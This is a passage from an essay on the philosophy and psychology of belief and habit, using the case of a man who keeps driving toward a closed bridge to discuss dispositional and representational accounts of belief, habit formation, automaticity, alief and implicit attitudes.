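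They dislike the picture of a belief box, though. They explain that the box was a metaphor for the role a representation plays, not for a place. Ben can believe that the bridge is closed, hope that it is, or doubt it, using the same representation in a different role each time. How the mind arranges its storage is a separate question, and they think it has several separate stores.

The advantage of a stored item is that it can exist without being used. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum distinguish a failure of storage, where the representation is gone, from a failure of access, where some process can't retrieve it. Ben's mornings would be failures of access. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, add that the item needn't resemble a sentence. People have beliefs about how rosemary smells or how a friend's face looks, and no description they could give would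 capture everything they know.

Defenders of this account must accept some hidden parts, since it requires one or more stores and processes that put items in and take them out, but these can all be specialized mechanisms.

### Beliefs that nobody has thought of

Daniel Dennett once told an audience that wild zebras don't wear overcoats, and guessed that no one there had ever thought of this before. It would be strange to say that the audience only came to believe it then. But if they already believed it, what had they stored?

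The usual answer is that they had stored a few *core* beliefs about animals and clothes, and that the one about overcoats was *tacit*, or implicit in the philosophers' sense, and derivable from these. Schwitzgebel's *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (2025) argues against this answer with the example of Cynthia, who believes there is some Lucky Lager in her refrigerator door. She also believes there are at least three cheap beers in the kitchen, about four bottles in the usual place, and so on. If nine features, such as price and location, can each take ten values, she has 10⁹, or a billion, beliefs about her beer. Storing even 1% of them would take ten million representations. Nearly all of her beliefs must therefore be tacit, although stored beliefs were supposed to be the normal case.

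Defenders could say that believing something only requires having stored something from which it quickly follows, but this would count too many things as beliefs. A number is divisible by 3 only if the sum of its digits is, so anyone who knows this rule can quickly work out that 112 is not (1 + 1 + 2 = 4). Most people who know the rule still don't believe this about 112 until they work it out. Before then, they are only disposed to come to believe it.

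Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that experiments can tell stored beliefs from derived ones because, other things being equal, making an inference takes longer than activating a representation. A person who has stored "there are eight planets" should agree to it faster than to "there are fewer than 127 planets". They admit that other things often aren't equal, since recalling an old password may take longer than judging that there are more atoms in the universe than presidents named Bush. Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone could separate the time an inference takes from the time it takes to process the words, and he sees no evidence for a sharp division between core and tacit beliefs. He seems right that response times won't reveal which of Cynthia's billion beliefs is the core one, but they might still show that some come to mind more readily than others, which both sides expect.

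A dispositionalist can explain Dennett's zebra example more easily. His listeners would have been astonished to meet a zebra in an overcoat, so they already matched much of the stereotype of someone who believes that zebras don't wear them. The border between believing something and being about to believe it is still blurred, but someone who thinks that belief comes in degrees can accept that.

### Does a disposition explain conduct or only redescribe it?

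Suppose someone asks why Ben turned around at the bridge, and we answer that he was disposed to. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum object that this leaves out the cause. A fragile glass doesn't break until something hits it, and a disposition to act likewise needs a mental event to set it off. They think this event is the activation of a representation.

They answer two replies a dispositionalist could make. The first is that whatever underlies the disposition does the causing. They consider the project of matching each belief with a kind of brain state no longer viable, and if the basis is psychological, they see no candidate except a representation. The second reply is that beliefs don't cause anything. But they take inference to be a causal process, and Ben infers that he needs another route from his beliefs that the bridge is closed and that his route crosses it.

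They also cite an old experiment in which Jerome Bruner and his colleagues had people sort playing cards. People told to make a pile of spades and clubs were faster and made fewer errors than people told to make a pile of cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts, even though the two piles contain the same cards. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain the difference by the "not" in the second group's representation of the task, which adds a step for each card. A dispositionalist can report that one group is disposed to sort slowly, but can't explain why. The experiment is good evidence that the form of a thought matters while a person is using it, but weaker evidence about the form, if any, of a belief the person isn't using.

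Moore and Botterill raise an older objection, that a belief leads to nothing in particular except in combination with other mental states. Socrates believed that the cup contained hemlock, and he drank it. If you believe that it is 6:30 a.m., you may jump out of bed or pull up the covers, depending on whether you have a train to catch. Someone who believes that Napoleon died on St. Helena will, they suggest, at most say so when asked, if he wants to be informative. They conclude that beliefs differ from traits like greed, which do show in characteristic behavior. They compare defining a belief by its usual effects to defining the distance between two places by how long the journey takes on various forms of transport.

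Schwitzgebel has a reasonable answer to the first half of this. The hemlock objection defeats attempts to define mental states in purely physical terms, because the definition of a belief will always have to mention desires. Schwitzgebel never set out to do that, so his stereotypes can include "goes to the fridge *if* he wants a beer". He could add that the belief about Napoleon has more effects than it seems to, since someone who holds it would be puzzled by a plaque in Paris marking the room where Napoleon died. But he admits that the list of conditions never ends.

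Schwitzgebel's *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022) answers the charge of shallowness with a new version of the comparison with extraverts. In this version, a psychologist insists that every extravert has an internal switch set to "E", because otherwise we couldn't explain extraverted behavior. Something inside extraverts does explain their behavior, but that is no reason to believe in the switch or to define extraversion by it. In the same way, something inside Ben explains his conduct, and it might even turn out to be a stored sentence, but either way he would count as believing that the bridge is closed.

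In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* (2023), Schwitzgebel also responds to the demand for causes by asking which representation is supposed to do the causing. When Ben turns around, is it "the bridge is closed", "the bridge is closed to cars" or "the bridge is closed this month"? If beliefs are separate items, there should be a right answer, and he finds it absurd to look for one. Defenders of representationalism can say that a person "stores" a representation whenever he has the right dispositions, but then they agree with Schwitzgebel in different words. Or they can commit to a definite design for the mind and risk being wrong about it.

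Neither account yet fully explains Ben's case. On the dispositional account, he is disposed to forget until he sees the bridge, which does little more than restate what happened. On the representational account, he stored the belief but failed to access it, which also restates what happened until someone specifies what access depends on and checks this independently. The representational account is more likely to become an explanation, because it points to processes that an experimenter could study. The dispositional account seems closer to what people mean when they say that Ben believes something, and Schwitzgebel offered it in 2002 as a supplement to representational theories, not a replacement.

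### One set of connections for many beliefs

Both sides have mostly argued about beliefs one at a time, but beliefs may be impossible to separate in a connectionist network, a model made of simple units that pass signals to one another. The network stores what it has learned in the strengths of the connections between units, and every connection can contribute to every answer.

A network with two connections and made-up numbers is enough to show this. To judge a sentence, the network multiplies each of two input signals by the strength of its connection and adds the results. A total of 1 means "true" and −1 means "false". "The bridge is closed" arrives as the signals (1, 1) and "the ferry is closed" as (1, −1). With strengths of 0 and 1, the totals are 1 and −1, so the network judges the first sentence true and the second false. If the ferry then closes too, the network has to give a total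 of 1 for both sentences, and only strengths of 1 and 0 do that. Both connections have to change, although only the answer about the ferry does. The answer about the bridge depended entirely on the second connection before the change and depends entirely on the first after it, so neither connection was itself the belief about the bridge.

William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon (1990) trained a network to judge sixteen sentences, such as "dogs have fur", true or false. They then trained another network on the same sentences plus one more, and the connection strengths differed throughout. They could find no part of either network that stood for a particular sentence.

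Ramsey and his colleagues thought that this threatened the everyday idea of belief. Suppose Alice has two reasons to go to her office, because she believes that she can deal with her email there and that she can talk to her research assistant. We assume that she might go because of the first belief alone, even though she also holds the second. In a network where everything she knows contributes to every answer, it seems to make no sense to say that only one of the beliefs made her go. They concluded that *if* human memory works like this, there are no such things as beliefs.

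Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn had already argued that such networks might only describe the hardware on which a sentence-like system runs. The conclusion also depends on the assumption that beliefs must be separate causes. If a belief is a pattern of dispositions, it doesn't need its own set of connections, just as an extravert's friendliness and talkativeness don't need separate sets. But anyone who holds this view must give up the idea that exactly one of Alice's beliefs led her to act, or find another way to make sense of it.

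The distributed account is the least compatible with a hidden subsystem. The same connections store both the news about the bridge and the usual route, so the network has different states but no separate part where a belief could be hidden.

### Doing without stored beliefs

Matthew Frise (2018) suggested a more drastic solution while addressing a problem in the theory of knowledge, which is how a belief can be justified while the person isn't thinking of any evidence for it. He asked whether believing something requires a special relation to a mental representation of it. If it doesn't, he thought, existing theories of justification can handle the problem. If it does, there are no stored beliefs to justify, because people construct representations when they remember instead of keeping finished ones in memory.

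On the second option, Ben has no belief about the bridge during the film, but he can form one very quickly when his spouse asks. This implies that people who are fast asleep believe almost nothing, which is hard to accept, though perhaps no harder than a billion beliefs about beer. The proposal also leaves the original question partly open. Ben can construct the right answer and the man who never saw the email can't, so some trace of the email must last through the film. Frise would accept the trace but deny that it is a belief. His view requires a specialized mechanism that builds beliefs when they are needed, but not a store of finished ones.

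Crane and Farkas (2026), in *Lack of Attitude*, keep the talk of standing beliefs but treat it as a kind of modeling. They hold that saying what someone believes gives a useful, simplified picture of the person's unconscious dispositions, and that no robust, enduring state need correspond to it. Crane (2017) called what lies underneath a "worldview", a person's whole attitude to reality, which can be less definite and less coherent than the sentences we use to describe it. On this view, Ben's spouse can say truly enough that he has believed all evening that the bridge is closed, even if nothing in his head determines whether he believes it is completely closed or closed only to cars.

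## How repetition turns a decision into a habit

When Ben started his job, he looked at a map, compared a few routes to work and chose the bridge because it was quickest. Hundreds of drives later, he makes the same turns without comparing routes, even after the email. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) describe a professor who makes the same kind of mistake. He heads for the door he has used for years, perhaps while thinking about his research, although he knows it recently closed for renovations. Both men once had a reason for going that way, but it isn't obvious what happened to the reason as the action became a habit.

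### Practice in a letter search

Shiffrin and Schneider (1977), in *Controlled and Automatic Human Information Processing*, followed four people as a difficult task became automatic. In each trial, participants were given four consonants to look for, then saw twenty displays of two letters each, with each display lasting a fifth of a second. At most one of the forty letters was a target. For two participants, the targets always came from the start of the alphabet (B to L) and the other letters from the end (Q to Z). The other two had the reverse.

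At first, participants found just over half of the targets. After 1,500 trials they found about 90%, and their false alarms had fallen from about 12% to 3%. They reported repeating the four target letters to themselves for roughly the first 600 trials, which took a lot of attention. After that, they only glanced at the letters before starting.

The experimenters then swapped the two sets of letters and told the participants. Even though they knew about the swap, the participants did much worse than they had as beginners. They had needed about 900 trials to reach 90% the first time, and now they needed about 2,100. Shiffrin and Schneider proposed that the old targets had come to attract attention automatically, so someone looking for an R kept noticing the Bs.

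The effect was even larger in people with roughly 20,000 trials of practice, who had always searched either for digits among consonants or for consonants among digits. When they had to do the opposite, their estimated rate of finding both targets in a trial fell from about 80% to about 20%. Although they knew exactly what they had practiced, all of them had predicted that the swap would make no difference, and they were "uniformly startled and even dismayed".

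Practice has to be consistent to turn a decision into a habit. When a letter could be a target on one trial and a distraction on the next, people still had to search deliberately even after practice, and each extra letter made the task harder. Ben's practice has been consistent, since he has made the same first turn out of his driveway every working day for years.

### Compiled rules and remembered answers

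In *Skill Acquisition*, Anderson (1985) proposed that practice turns knowledge a person can state into procedures. A beginner starts with knowledge such as instructions or a worked example, and uses general methods, such as copying the example, to work out what to do. *Compilation* then collapses these steps into a single rule of the form "IF this is the goal and this is the situation, THEN do that".

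Anderson's main example is a woman, BR, who was learning the programming language LISP and had to write a short program that returns the first item in a list. She didn't know what a parameter was, so she worked piece by piece through a template and an example program that converted temperatures, guessing what belonged in each place. After Anderson's computer simulation had solved the problem in the same way, it formed a rule that produced the outline of such a program without going back to the example. Students improved about as abruptly between this exercise and a similar one. The median number of mistakes in the outline fell from two to zero, and the median time to type it fell from 237 seconds to 96.

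On his first morning, Ben might have read "left at the church", looked for a church, decided that this must be the one, and turned. The compiled rule would be "IF you are driving to work and you are at the church, THEN turn left". It doesn't include the directions or the fact that the bridge is to the left. Every successful use strengthens the rule, and stronger rules apply faster.

A compiled rule is faster to use than the fact it came from, but it is also less flexible. In *The Role of Examples and Rules* (Anderson, Fincham and Douglass, 1997), people memorized the times of two weekly sessions for each of eight sports. Skydiving, for example, might take place at 5 p.m. on Saturday and then at 4 p.m. on Monday. The participants then learned that each pair of times illustrated a rule, in this case that the second session is always two days later and one hour earlier. Anyone who knows this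 rule can work out the second session from the first, or the first from the second. But as people practiced one direction over several days, they became better at that direction than at the other.

Logan (1988) argues instead, in *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization*, that people stop working out the answer because they remember it. Children first add 4 and 3 by counting, and later they just know that the answer is 7. Logan gave adults a similar task with letters, asking them whether equations such as E + 5 = J were true. At first people counted through the alphabet, and each additional letter added about 400 to 500 milliseconds. They saw each of 80 equations 72 times over 12 sessions, and by the end additional letters added almost no time. In a thirteenth session, they got equations from the other half of the alphabet, and each letter again added about 400 milliseconds. They had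 sped up by learning the 80 answers, not by counting faster.

People's response time (RT) usually falls with practice along the curve RT = a + bN⁻ᶜ. Here N is the number of times the person has practiced the problem, a is the fastest time they could ever reach, b is how much they can improve, and c is how quickly they improve. For correct equations that added 2, Logan's best fit was a = 384 milliseconds, b = 2,052 milliseconds and c = 0.317. This gives about 2.4 seconds for the first attempt, 1.4 for the tenth and 0.9 for the seventy-second, so most of the improvement comes early.

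Logan derives this curve from a race between memory and calculation. Each encounter with a problem leaves a separate trace in memory, and paying attention to the problem again starts retrieving those traces, whether or not the person wants to. The person can answer as soon as they retrieve one trace or finish the calculation. The fastest of ten traces will usually arrive sooner than the fastest of two, but adding ten more to a thousand hardly matters. On this account, when Ben sees the church, he starts retrieving memories of hundreds of drives on which he turned left there. The email, which didn't mention the church, left only one trace. *Motor control for instance* extends the idea to movements as basic as reaching and walking, so it may apply to steering too.

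Anderson and Logan could both be right. In the skydiving experiments, people got better in the direction they had practiced and also did better on problems they had seen before, as we would expect if they had both compiled a rule and remembered the answers. Anderson and colleagues suggest four overlapping stages, in which people first compare a new problem with an example, then state a general rule, and gradually come to rely on compiled rules and remembered answers.

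### Planned and cached choice

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, studied habits using reinforcement learning, the mathematical study of how to learn which actions lead to reward. They compared two ways of estimating an action's value, the total reward one can expect from taking it.

The first is to plan. Ben could imagine turning left at the church, reaching the bridge, crossing it and arriving at work. This takes time, and errors can build up with every step he imagines, but he can use new information immediately. The second is to store, or *cache*, a single number for each action and adjust it after each experience. A simple rule for doing this is

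V ← V + α(r − V)

where V is the cached value, r is the reward the action has just produced, and α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. The difference r − V is the prediction error, which is how much better or worse things went than expected. The rule moves V a fraction α of the way toward the latest reward. (When a task has several steps, r also includes the cached value of the situation the action leads to, so the first turn out of the driveway can gain value from an office miles away.)

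Suppose that V starts at 0, α is 0.2 and each drive over the bridge brings a reward of 1. After the first drive, V is 0.2. After the second, it is 0.2 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.36, and after the next three it is 0.49, 0.59 and 0.67. Now suppose the bridge closes, so the drive brings a reward of 0. If Ben plans, he will drop the route as soon as he reads the email, because he can no longer imagine getting across. The cached value, however, stays at 0.67 until he drives to the bridge again. It falls to 0.54 after the first failed trip, 0.43 after the second and 0.34 after the third. If the detour has a cached value of 0.4 and Ben takes the route with the higher value, he will drive to the bridge three mornings in a row and take the detour on the fourth.

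With longer practice, V would have been close to 1, and Ben would have made the mistake five times. Either way, the habit eventually wears out, whereas we supposed that he keeps making the mistake every morning. His old route does still get him to work, though late. If arriving late is worth 0.5 to him, the value of the old route will settle near 0.5 and never fall below the detour's 0.4, so he will keep taking it.

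Drummond and Niv (2024), in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, use almost the same example. Someone who hears about a roadblock can immediately plan around it, but the news doesn't affect a cached value, which changes only through direct experience.

Daw and colleagues suggest that the brain uses whichever estimate is less uncertain. Planning is better when a person has little experience, and caching is better after plenty of practice and when the goal is many steps away. A specialized mechanism could compare the two levels of uncertainty, so this doesn't require an inner judge.

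The two kinds of control can alternate within one sequence of actions. Drummond and Niv describe an experiment by Balleine and colleagues in which hungry rats learned to press a lever and then pull a chain to get food. When the rats were full, they kept pressing the lever but pulled the chain much less. One explanation is that the rats could plan the last step before the food but relied on a cached value for the earlier one. Ben likewise makes the early turns as usual and reconsiders when he is nearly at the bridge, though in his case seeing the bridge also reminds him of the email.

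### What a cached value leaves out

Drummond and Niv explain that a cached value, such as the 0.67 for the drive, is a total without a breakdown, so when the world changes, there is no way to find the affected part and correct only that. The number doesn't show whether the drive was good because it was short, had a nice view, or went past a coffee stand. No part of it is about the bridge either, so the news that the bridge is closed can't be used to correct it.

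This limits what Ben can find out by reflecting. Suppose a colleague asks why he drove that way, and he answers that the bridge is the quickest route. If a cached value was guiding him, he can't have found that reason in it, because a cached value contains no reasons. He must have put the explanation together afterward, perhaps from what he knows about the city or from a memory of studying the map. It may be a true account of how the habit started. He may also have a standing belief that the bridge is quickest, but that belief is separate from the habit, and recalling it doesn't reveal what made him turn left.

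This could help explain why participants in Mazar and Wood's studies gave habit too little credit for their own behavior. If a habit doesn't include a reason for acting, people would have to infer their motives, and the participants may have been doing that. Or they may not have considered "out of habit" much of an explanation.

How much is lost depends on what practice stores in memory. A compiled rule includes a goal in its IF part. Logan's traces include more, because each one records the person's goal and how they interpreted what they saw. If Ben's habit consists of hundreds of remembered drives, he might be able to recall one on which he chose the bridge to avoid traffic. So caching implies that there is no stored belief behind a habit for reflection to recover, but automaticity in general does not.

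### Testing for habits in rats and people

To find out why a rat presses a lever, experimenters can test whether it still presses when it no longer wants the food that pressing produces. In this outcome devaluation test, the rat first learns to press the lever for food. Away from the lever, the experimenter then makes the food less desirable, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by giving it an injection after it eats so that it feels ill. The rat then gets access to the lever again, but pressing it produces no food. If it did, the rat could learn from getting food it no longer wants, and the test would not isolate what it had learned before.

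After moderate training, rats press much less for the devalued food, which suggests they were pressing to get it. After extensive training, they press about as much as they did before the food was devalued. Drummond and Niv give 4 daily sessions as an example of short training and 15 of extensive training. But extensive training doesn't always produce a habit. Daw and colleagues note that rats remained sensitive to devaluation when they had two actions that led to two different foods.

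Damage to different brain regions can reverse each result. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, stop pressing for devalued food even after extensive training. Rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex, at the front of the brain, keep pressing even after moderate training. These findings are good evidence that two partly separate mechanisms control the pressing, but not that either mechanism contains an inner agent.

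The same result has been surprisingly hard to get with people. de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, reported five failed attempts to induce habits experimentally. Four laboratories running a joint preregistered experiment also found no statistical evidence that more training made people's behavior more habitual. *Kicking the habit* (2018) cast doubt on some of the earlier successes by showing that, in one widely used test, people knew enough about the outcomes that they could have chosen their seemingly habitual responses on purpose.

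People may not form habits of this kind, a few laboratory sessions may be too little practice, or people may form habits but plan quickly enough to hide them. Hardwick, Forrence and colleagues (2019) tested the last possibility in *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation* by limiting how long people had to respond. Participants practiced matching four images to four responses for several days, and then the experimenters swapped the correct responses for two of the images. With enough time, people could follow the new rule. When they had to respond about 300 to 600 milliseconds after an image appeared, they were most likely to give the old response. In Hardwick and colleagues' model, this happens because the brain prepares the habitual response first and then replaces it if there is time.

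The result is strong evidence that an old response can persist in someone who knows it is now wrong, and that an ordinary test might miss it. It is weaker evidence for cached values, because the experiment changed which response was correct, not how much anyone wanted the outcome. A compiled rule or remembered answers could explain the errors just as well.

Ben also has minutes to think rather than half a second, so an experiment by van Timmeren, Watson and colleagues, in *Taxing working memory shifts the balance from goals to stimulus-response habits*, may be more relevant to his case. Half of their participants had to keep other information in mind during the test, and they more often failed to hold back a practiced response when its outcome had lost its value. If Ben spends the drive thinking about a meeting, he could have the same difficulty all the way to the bridge.

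### The four marks of automaticity

People often call habits unconscious when they mean that they are automatic. The psychologist John Bargh distinguished four things that "automatic" can mean. A person may be unaware of the process, may not have intended to start it, may need little attention for it (efficiency), or may be unable to stop or change it. Researchers have never agreed which properties an automatic process must have. Logan counted three in one influential list, five in another and twelve in a third. In *Automatic and Control Processing and Attention*, Schneider, Dumais and Shiffrin suggested a definition based on limited capacity and control that doesn't mention awareness.

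The four marks often occur separately, so we can't infer that a habit is unconscious from the fact that it is effortless. If you print the word "blue" in red ink and ask people to name the color of the ink, the word slows them down. They read it without intending to, but they are aware of it. Reading the word isn't entirely effortless either, since Logan cites experiments in which it interfered much more when people were paying attention to it. People can also partly control whether they read it, because the interference can disappear when they search the word for a particular letter instead.

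Skilled typists need to think little about individual keys, yet they can often stop within a keystroke of noticing an error. Logan concludes that people can intentionally start, guide and stop a process even if it is also able to run without intention.

Even the efficiency that comes with practice may be limited to certain combinations of tasks. A practiced person can often do a second task at the same time, which is usually taken as a sign that the first needs less attention. Logan suggests that practice may only change *which* tasks interfere. Once someone remembers that E + 5 = J, counting something else may no longer distract them, but having to remember something else might.

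Logan thinks the evidence that automatic processes are unconscious comes mainly from how they feel. Someone who counts from E to J can notice the steps, but someone who remembers the answer is aware of the question and then of the answer, with no steps in between. Drivers who can't remember stopping at the last traffic light may still have been aware of it at the time. On Logan's account, they stored a trace of it but can't pick it out from thousands of similar ones.

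Ben's drive to the bridge is automatic in that it is unintended (he didn't decide this morning to go that way) and efficient (it takes little of his attention). But he is conscious of the road and could tell a passenger where he is going. He is also in control, since he could turn off at any corner if the passenger mentioned the closure.

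## Why what people say and what they do can disagree

In March 2007, a horseshoe-shaped glass walkway opened 4,000 feet above the floor of the Grand Canyon. It extends 70 feet from the rim, and visitors can look straight down through it. A reporter saw one woman cling to the glass side with one hand and a security guard's arm with the other, not daring to move toward the transparent middle.

The woman on the walkway presumably believed that it would hold. Gendler (2007), in *Alief and Belief*, points out that nobody with any doubt about a platform that high would willingly step onto it. But the woman was also in another state, which Gendler calls an *alief*. Gendler describes its content roughly as "Really high up, long long way down. Not a safe place to be!"

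### Alief

Gendler defines a typical alief as a mental state with three linked parts: a representation of something (the drop), a feeling (fear) and a readiness to move (to step back). Something the person perceives or thinks of activates all three, whether or not the person notices. An alief only readies the movement, so a visitor can have one and still walk to the middle of the walkway. A person can also have the alief while sitting at home, in the sense that they would react this way on the walkway.

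Gendler rules out several more familiar explanations. The woman isn't trying to fool anyone, and she isn't deceiving herself, since she would readily say that the floor is safe. She isn't worrying about a small risk either, because she would hesitate even if she were certain. And she hasn't forgotten that the glass is solid, or she would do something much more dramatic than hesitate.

Gendler once left her wallet in New Haven and had to borrow cash from a friend at a meeting in Baltimore. While she was thanking him and explaining that she didn't have her wallet, she was searching her bag for the wallet to put the money in. Ben's case is similar, except that he doesn't think about the email until he sees the bridge, whereas Gendler was thinking about the missing wallet while she searched. Forgetting therefore explains much of what Ben did that morning but very little of Gendler's search. An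 alief might explain why Ben turns toward the bridge, but it wouldn't explain why his belief didn't come to mind and stop him.

The philosopher H. H. Price had described something similar, which he called half-belief. Some people step into a muddy street to avoid walking under a ladder, but walk under it when they are late for a train. Price thought they drop the half-belief when the circumstances change. Gendler replies that she couldn't drop her fear of the glass so easily. If her child were in danger on the other side of a chasm, she would cross a glass bridge to reach him, but she would still shudder, even though she was certain the bridge would hold.

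According to Gendler, an alief depends on associations built up through a person's experiences or those of their ancestors. It therefore doesn't respond to evidence as a belief should, and people can't choose it as they can choose what to imagine. An engineer's explanation of how much weight the glass can hold would probably do little to calm the frightened woman, but crossing it every day might help.

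### Between believing and not believing

Schwitzgebel thinks Gendler separates belief from habit too neatly. He imagines Juliet, a white philosophy professor who has studied the evidence on race and intelligence and argues sincerely that all races are equally intelligent. But when she looks around the room on the first day of class, the Black students never look bright to her, and she is more surprised when they make good comments than when other students do. Gendler would say that Juliet has an egalitarian belief and a racist alief. Schwitzgebel thinks she is in between believing and not believing that the races are equally intelligent.

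He compares Juliet to his computer, which is almost always stable but tends to crash after he prints something. He can call it stable if his son wants to play games on it, but not if a friend needs to print her dissertation. The most careful answer would be to say when it crashes. Similarly, if we want to know which side Juliet will take in a debate, we can say that she believes in equality. If a Black student is deciding whether to take her class, we should probably say that she doesn't.

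Schwitzgebel also holds that automatic reactions respond to evidence, as considered judgments do. After he starts parking in a new lot, he may immediately begin to walk in a different direction when leaving his office, without thinking about it. Someone who learns that "LOL" doesn't mean "lots of love" will soon react differently to it. Juliet's considered judgment, on the other hand, may be less open to evidence than she supposes, because it is tied to her liberal politics. Schwitzgebel therefore expects reasons to affect both her judgment and her automatic reactions to some extent, but neither perfectly.

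Aaron Zimmerman, who holds a view like Gendler's, argues that it would be inappropriate to call someone like Ben ignorant or to try to persuade him with arguments. That seems right, but Schwitzgebel notes that we can remind Ben of the evidence he is neglecting, and that Ben can criticize himself for stupidly thinking the bridge was open. So we respond to Ben partly as someone who knows the bridge is closed and partly as someone who doesn't.

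Schwitzgebel questions the idea that Juliet switches between two beliefs. He asks what she would believe while mowing the lawn, when she is thinking about neither race nor her students. She can also have both reactions at once, for example by undervaluing a Black student's essay on equality while agreeing with its conclusion. He thinks saying that she believes both things is no clearer, just as it would be confusing to call his computer both reliable and unreliable without saying when.

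In-between belief describes Juliet well, and it discourages us from asking which of her two attitudes is the real one. But it doesn't explain why her judgments and reactions disagree where they do.

### Can reasons change an automatic reaction?

Many psychologists assume that the attitudes they infer from implicit measures are associations, like the one between salt and pepper. In *Attitude, Inference, Association*, Mandelbaum (2014) argues that if this is right, we should be able to weaken these attitudes by repeatedly presenting one of the paired things alone (extinction) or pairing it with something else (counterconditioning), but not by rational argument. Mandelbaum holds that arguments do have an effect, and that implicit attitudes are beliefs, usually unconscious ones.

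*A Patchier Picture Still* (Stammers, 2017) discusses an experiment in which Briñol and colleagues gave people either a strong argument for hiring African American professors, based on their academic merits, or a weak one, based on the university's image. Both arguments used the phrase "African American professors" equally often, so they should have activated the same associations. But people who had read the strong argument showed less bias on an Implicit Association Test (IAT) than those who had read the weak one.

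Gawronski and colleagues showed people photographs of strangers paired with pleasant or unpleasant things. They then introduced a second group of strangers and told participants which of them the first group liked and disliked. On the implicit measure, participants preferred the people whom the unpleasant strangers disliked. If the mind only added up bad associations, those people should have seemed worse, because participants had seen them linked to two bad things, an unpleasant stranger and dislike.

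Gregg, Seibt and Banaji had some people read a sentence that described one fictional tribe as peaceful and another as savage. Others completed 240 trials that paired the tribes with those traits. Reading the sentence affected scores on an Implicit Association Test as strongly as completing the trials.

Neil Levy accepts that such results show implicit attitudes aren't mere associations, but he thinks they respond to reasons too erratically to be beliefs. In *Am I A Racist?*, he cites a finding that people will pay more for a sweater that a celebrity has worn, but less if someone has washed it since. People like clean clothes, so if they were just adding up good associations, they would pay more for the washed sweater. Participants seem to have inferred, without quite believing it, that washing the sweater removed something the celebrity had left on it.

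In an experiment by Rozin and colleagues, people preferred a drink made with sugar from a bottle labeled "sucrose, table sugar" to one made with sugar from a bottle labeled "not sodium cyanide, not poison". Gendler writes that they had watched the experimenter pour sugar into both bottles and had put the labels on themselves. They knew there was no cyanide, but the second label still put them off, even with the word "not" on it.

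In *Implicit attitudes and moral responsibility*, Levy calls implicit attitudes *patchy endorsements*. He argues that they represent things as being a certain way, but play a role in only some kinds of inference and respond to only some evidence, including some that ought not to change them. For example, Han and colleagues taught children facts about a Pokémon character, then showed them a video of other children expressing mistaken opinions about it. The children who watched the video rejected those opinions, but it still changed their implicit attitudes.

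Both sides also cite Gregg and colleagues. Levy describes an experiment in which people formed attitudes toward two tribes and then learned that the experimenters had mixed the tribes up. Their explicit attitudes reversed, but their implicit ones did not. Stammers reports that people's implicit attitudes moved partway when they read a sentence swapping the tribes' descriptions, but that counterconditioning had no effect on people who had learned about the tribes through repeated pairing. This is evidence against the theory that implicit attitudes are associations, because counterconditioning should change associations. The partial change fits Levy's view quite well, but Mandelbaum could reply that people often give up ordinary beliefs slowly.

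The effect of "not" is also less consistent than Rozin's sugar experiment suggests. In *Why implicit attitudes are (probably) not beliefs*, Madva (2016) argues that a belief must be sensitive to logical words such as "not" and "if", and that implicit attitudes seem to respond only to when and where people encounter things. But he grants that gaps in the evidence leave the matter open. In a later experiment that Stammers describes, Peters and Gawronski paired faces with personality traits and told participants which descriptions were false. On the implicit measure, participants rated a person with falsely good traits below a person with truly bad ones, so they must have registered which descriptions were false. The bottle in Rozin's experiment also had a red skull and crossbones beside the word "not", which made it an especially hard test.

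Stammers proposes that all these attitudes lie on a continuum, with implicit attitudes mostly at the less responsive end and beliefs mostly at the other, but with some overlap in the middle. For patchy endorsements to be a separate kind of state, every belief would have to respond to reasons more widely than every implicit attitude, with a clear gap between them. She seems right that this is too much to ask. Levy himself grants that people resist evidence against beliefs that are central to their identity. How well a state responds to reasons therefore can't settle by itself whether it is a belief. (There are still other options. *Implicit Bias as Mental Imagery* proposes that a biased reaction comes from imagery, not from a belief or an association.)

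### Two attitudes or one memory

Whatever we call Juliet's reaction, we still don't know whether her mind stores it separately from the view she states. In *A Model of Dual Attitudes* (2000), the psychologists Timothy Wilson, Samuel Lindsey and Tonya Schooler proposed that when people change their minds, the new attitude doesn't always replace the old one. On their theory, the old attitude can remain in memory and come up automatically, while the new one takes some effort to retrieve. If the person has the time and motivation to retrieve the new attitude, it overrides the old one. Otherwise, the old attitude guides what they do. Juliet may have picked up a prejudice as a child and later formed an egalitarian attitude without erasing the prejudice.

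Russell Fazio's MODE model ("motivation and opportunity as determinants") can explain the same behavior with one stored attitude. Olson and Fazio (2009) use the model to describe several paths from attitude to behavior. Encountering something activates a person's evaluation of it. If they have a reason and the opportunity to think further, they may say or do something that doesn't match this first reaction. Suppose a man hates his host's soup. He winces at the first spoonful and then says it's delicious. He also wants to be polite, so we don't need a second attitude toward the soup to explain his answer.

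Juliet is sincere, though, so politeness can't be the whole explanation. In Bertram Gawronski and Galen Bodenhausen's account, seeing a student activates associations, which produce a gut reaction. Juliet can then put that reaction into words, as "this student doesn't look bright", and check it against other things she accepts, such as the evidence that race is no guide to intelligence. If they conflict, she may reject the statement and sincerely say something else. The gut reaction can continue, because rejecting a statement doesn't remove the associations behind it. Juliet draws on the same memory for both the reaction and the judgment, but uses more of it for the judgment.

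A difference between a person's fast responses and considered answers is therefore weak evidence that they have two separate stores of attitudes. If Juliet scores differently on an Implicit Association Test (IAT) and a questionnaire, she may have two attitudes, or the tests may draw on the same memory in different ways.

The question of whether there are two stores may not even be clear. In *The Fragmentation of Belief*, Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021) see no important difference between having two databases of which we can use only one at a time and having one database of which we can use only half. They think we can ask whether limited access comes from poor search or poor organization, but say they have "absolutely no idea of how to go about addressing" that question.

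### Teaching people to like and dislike the same man

A more promising test for two attitudes is whether people learn them differently. If they do, an experimenter should be able to teach someone to like and dislike the same man at the same time. Rydell, McConnell and colleagues (2006) tried this in *Of Two Minds*.

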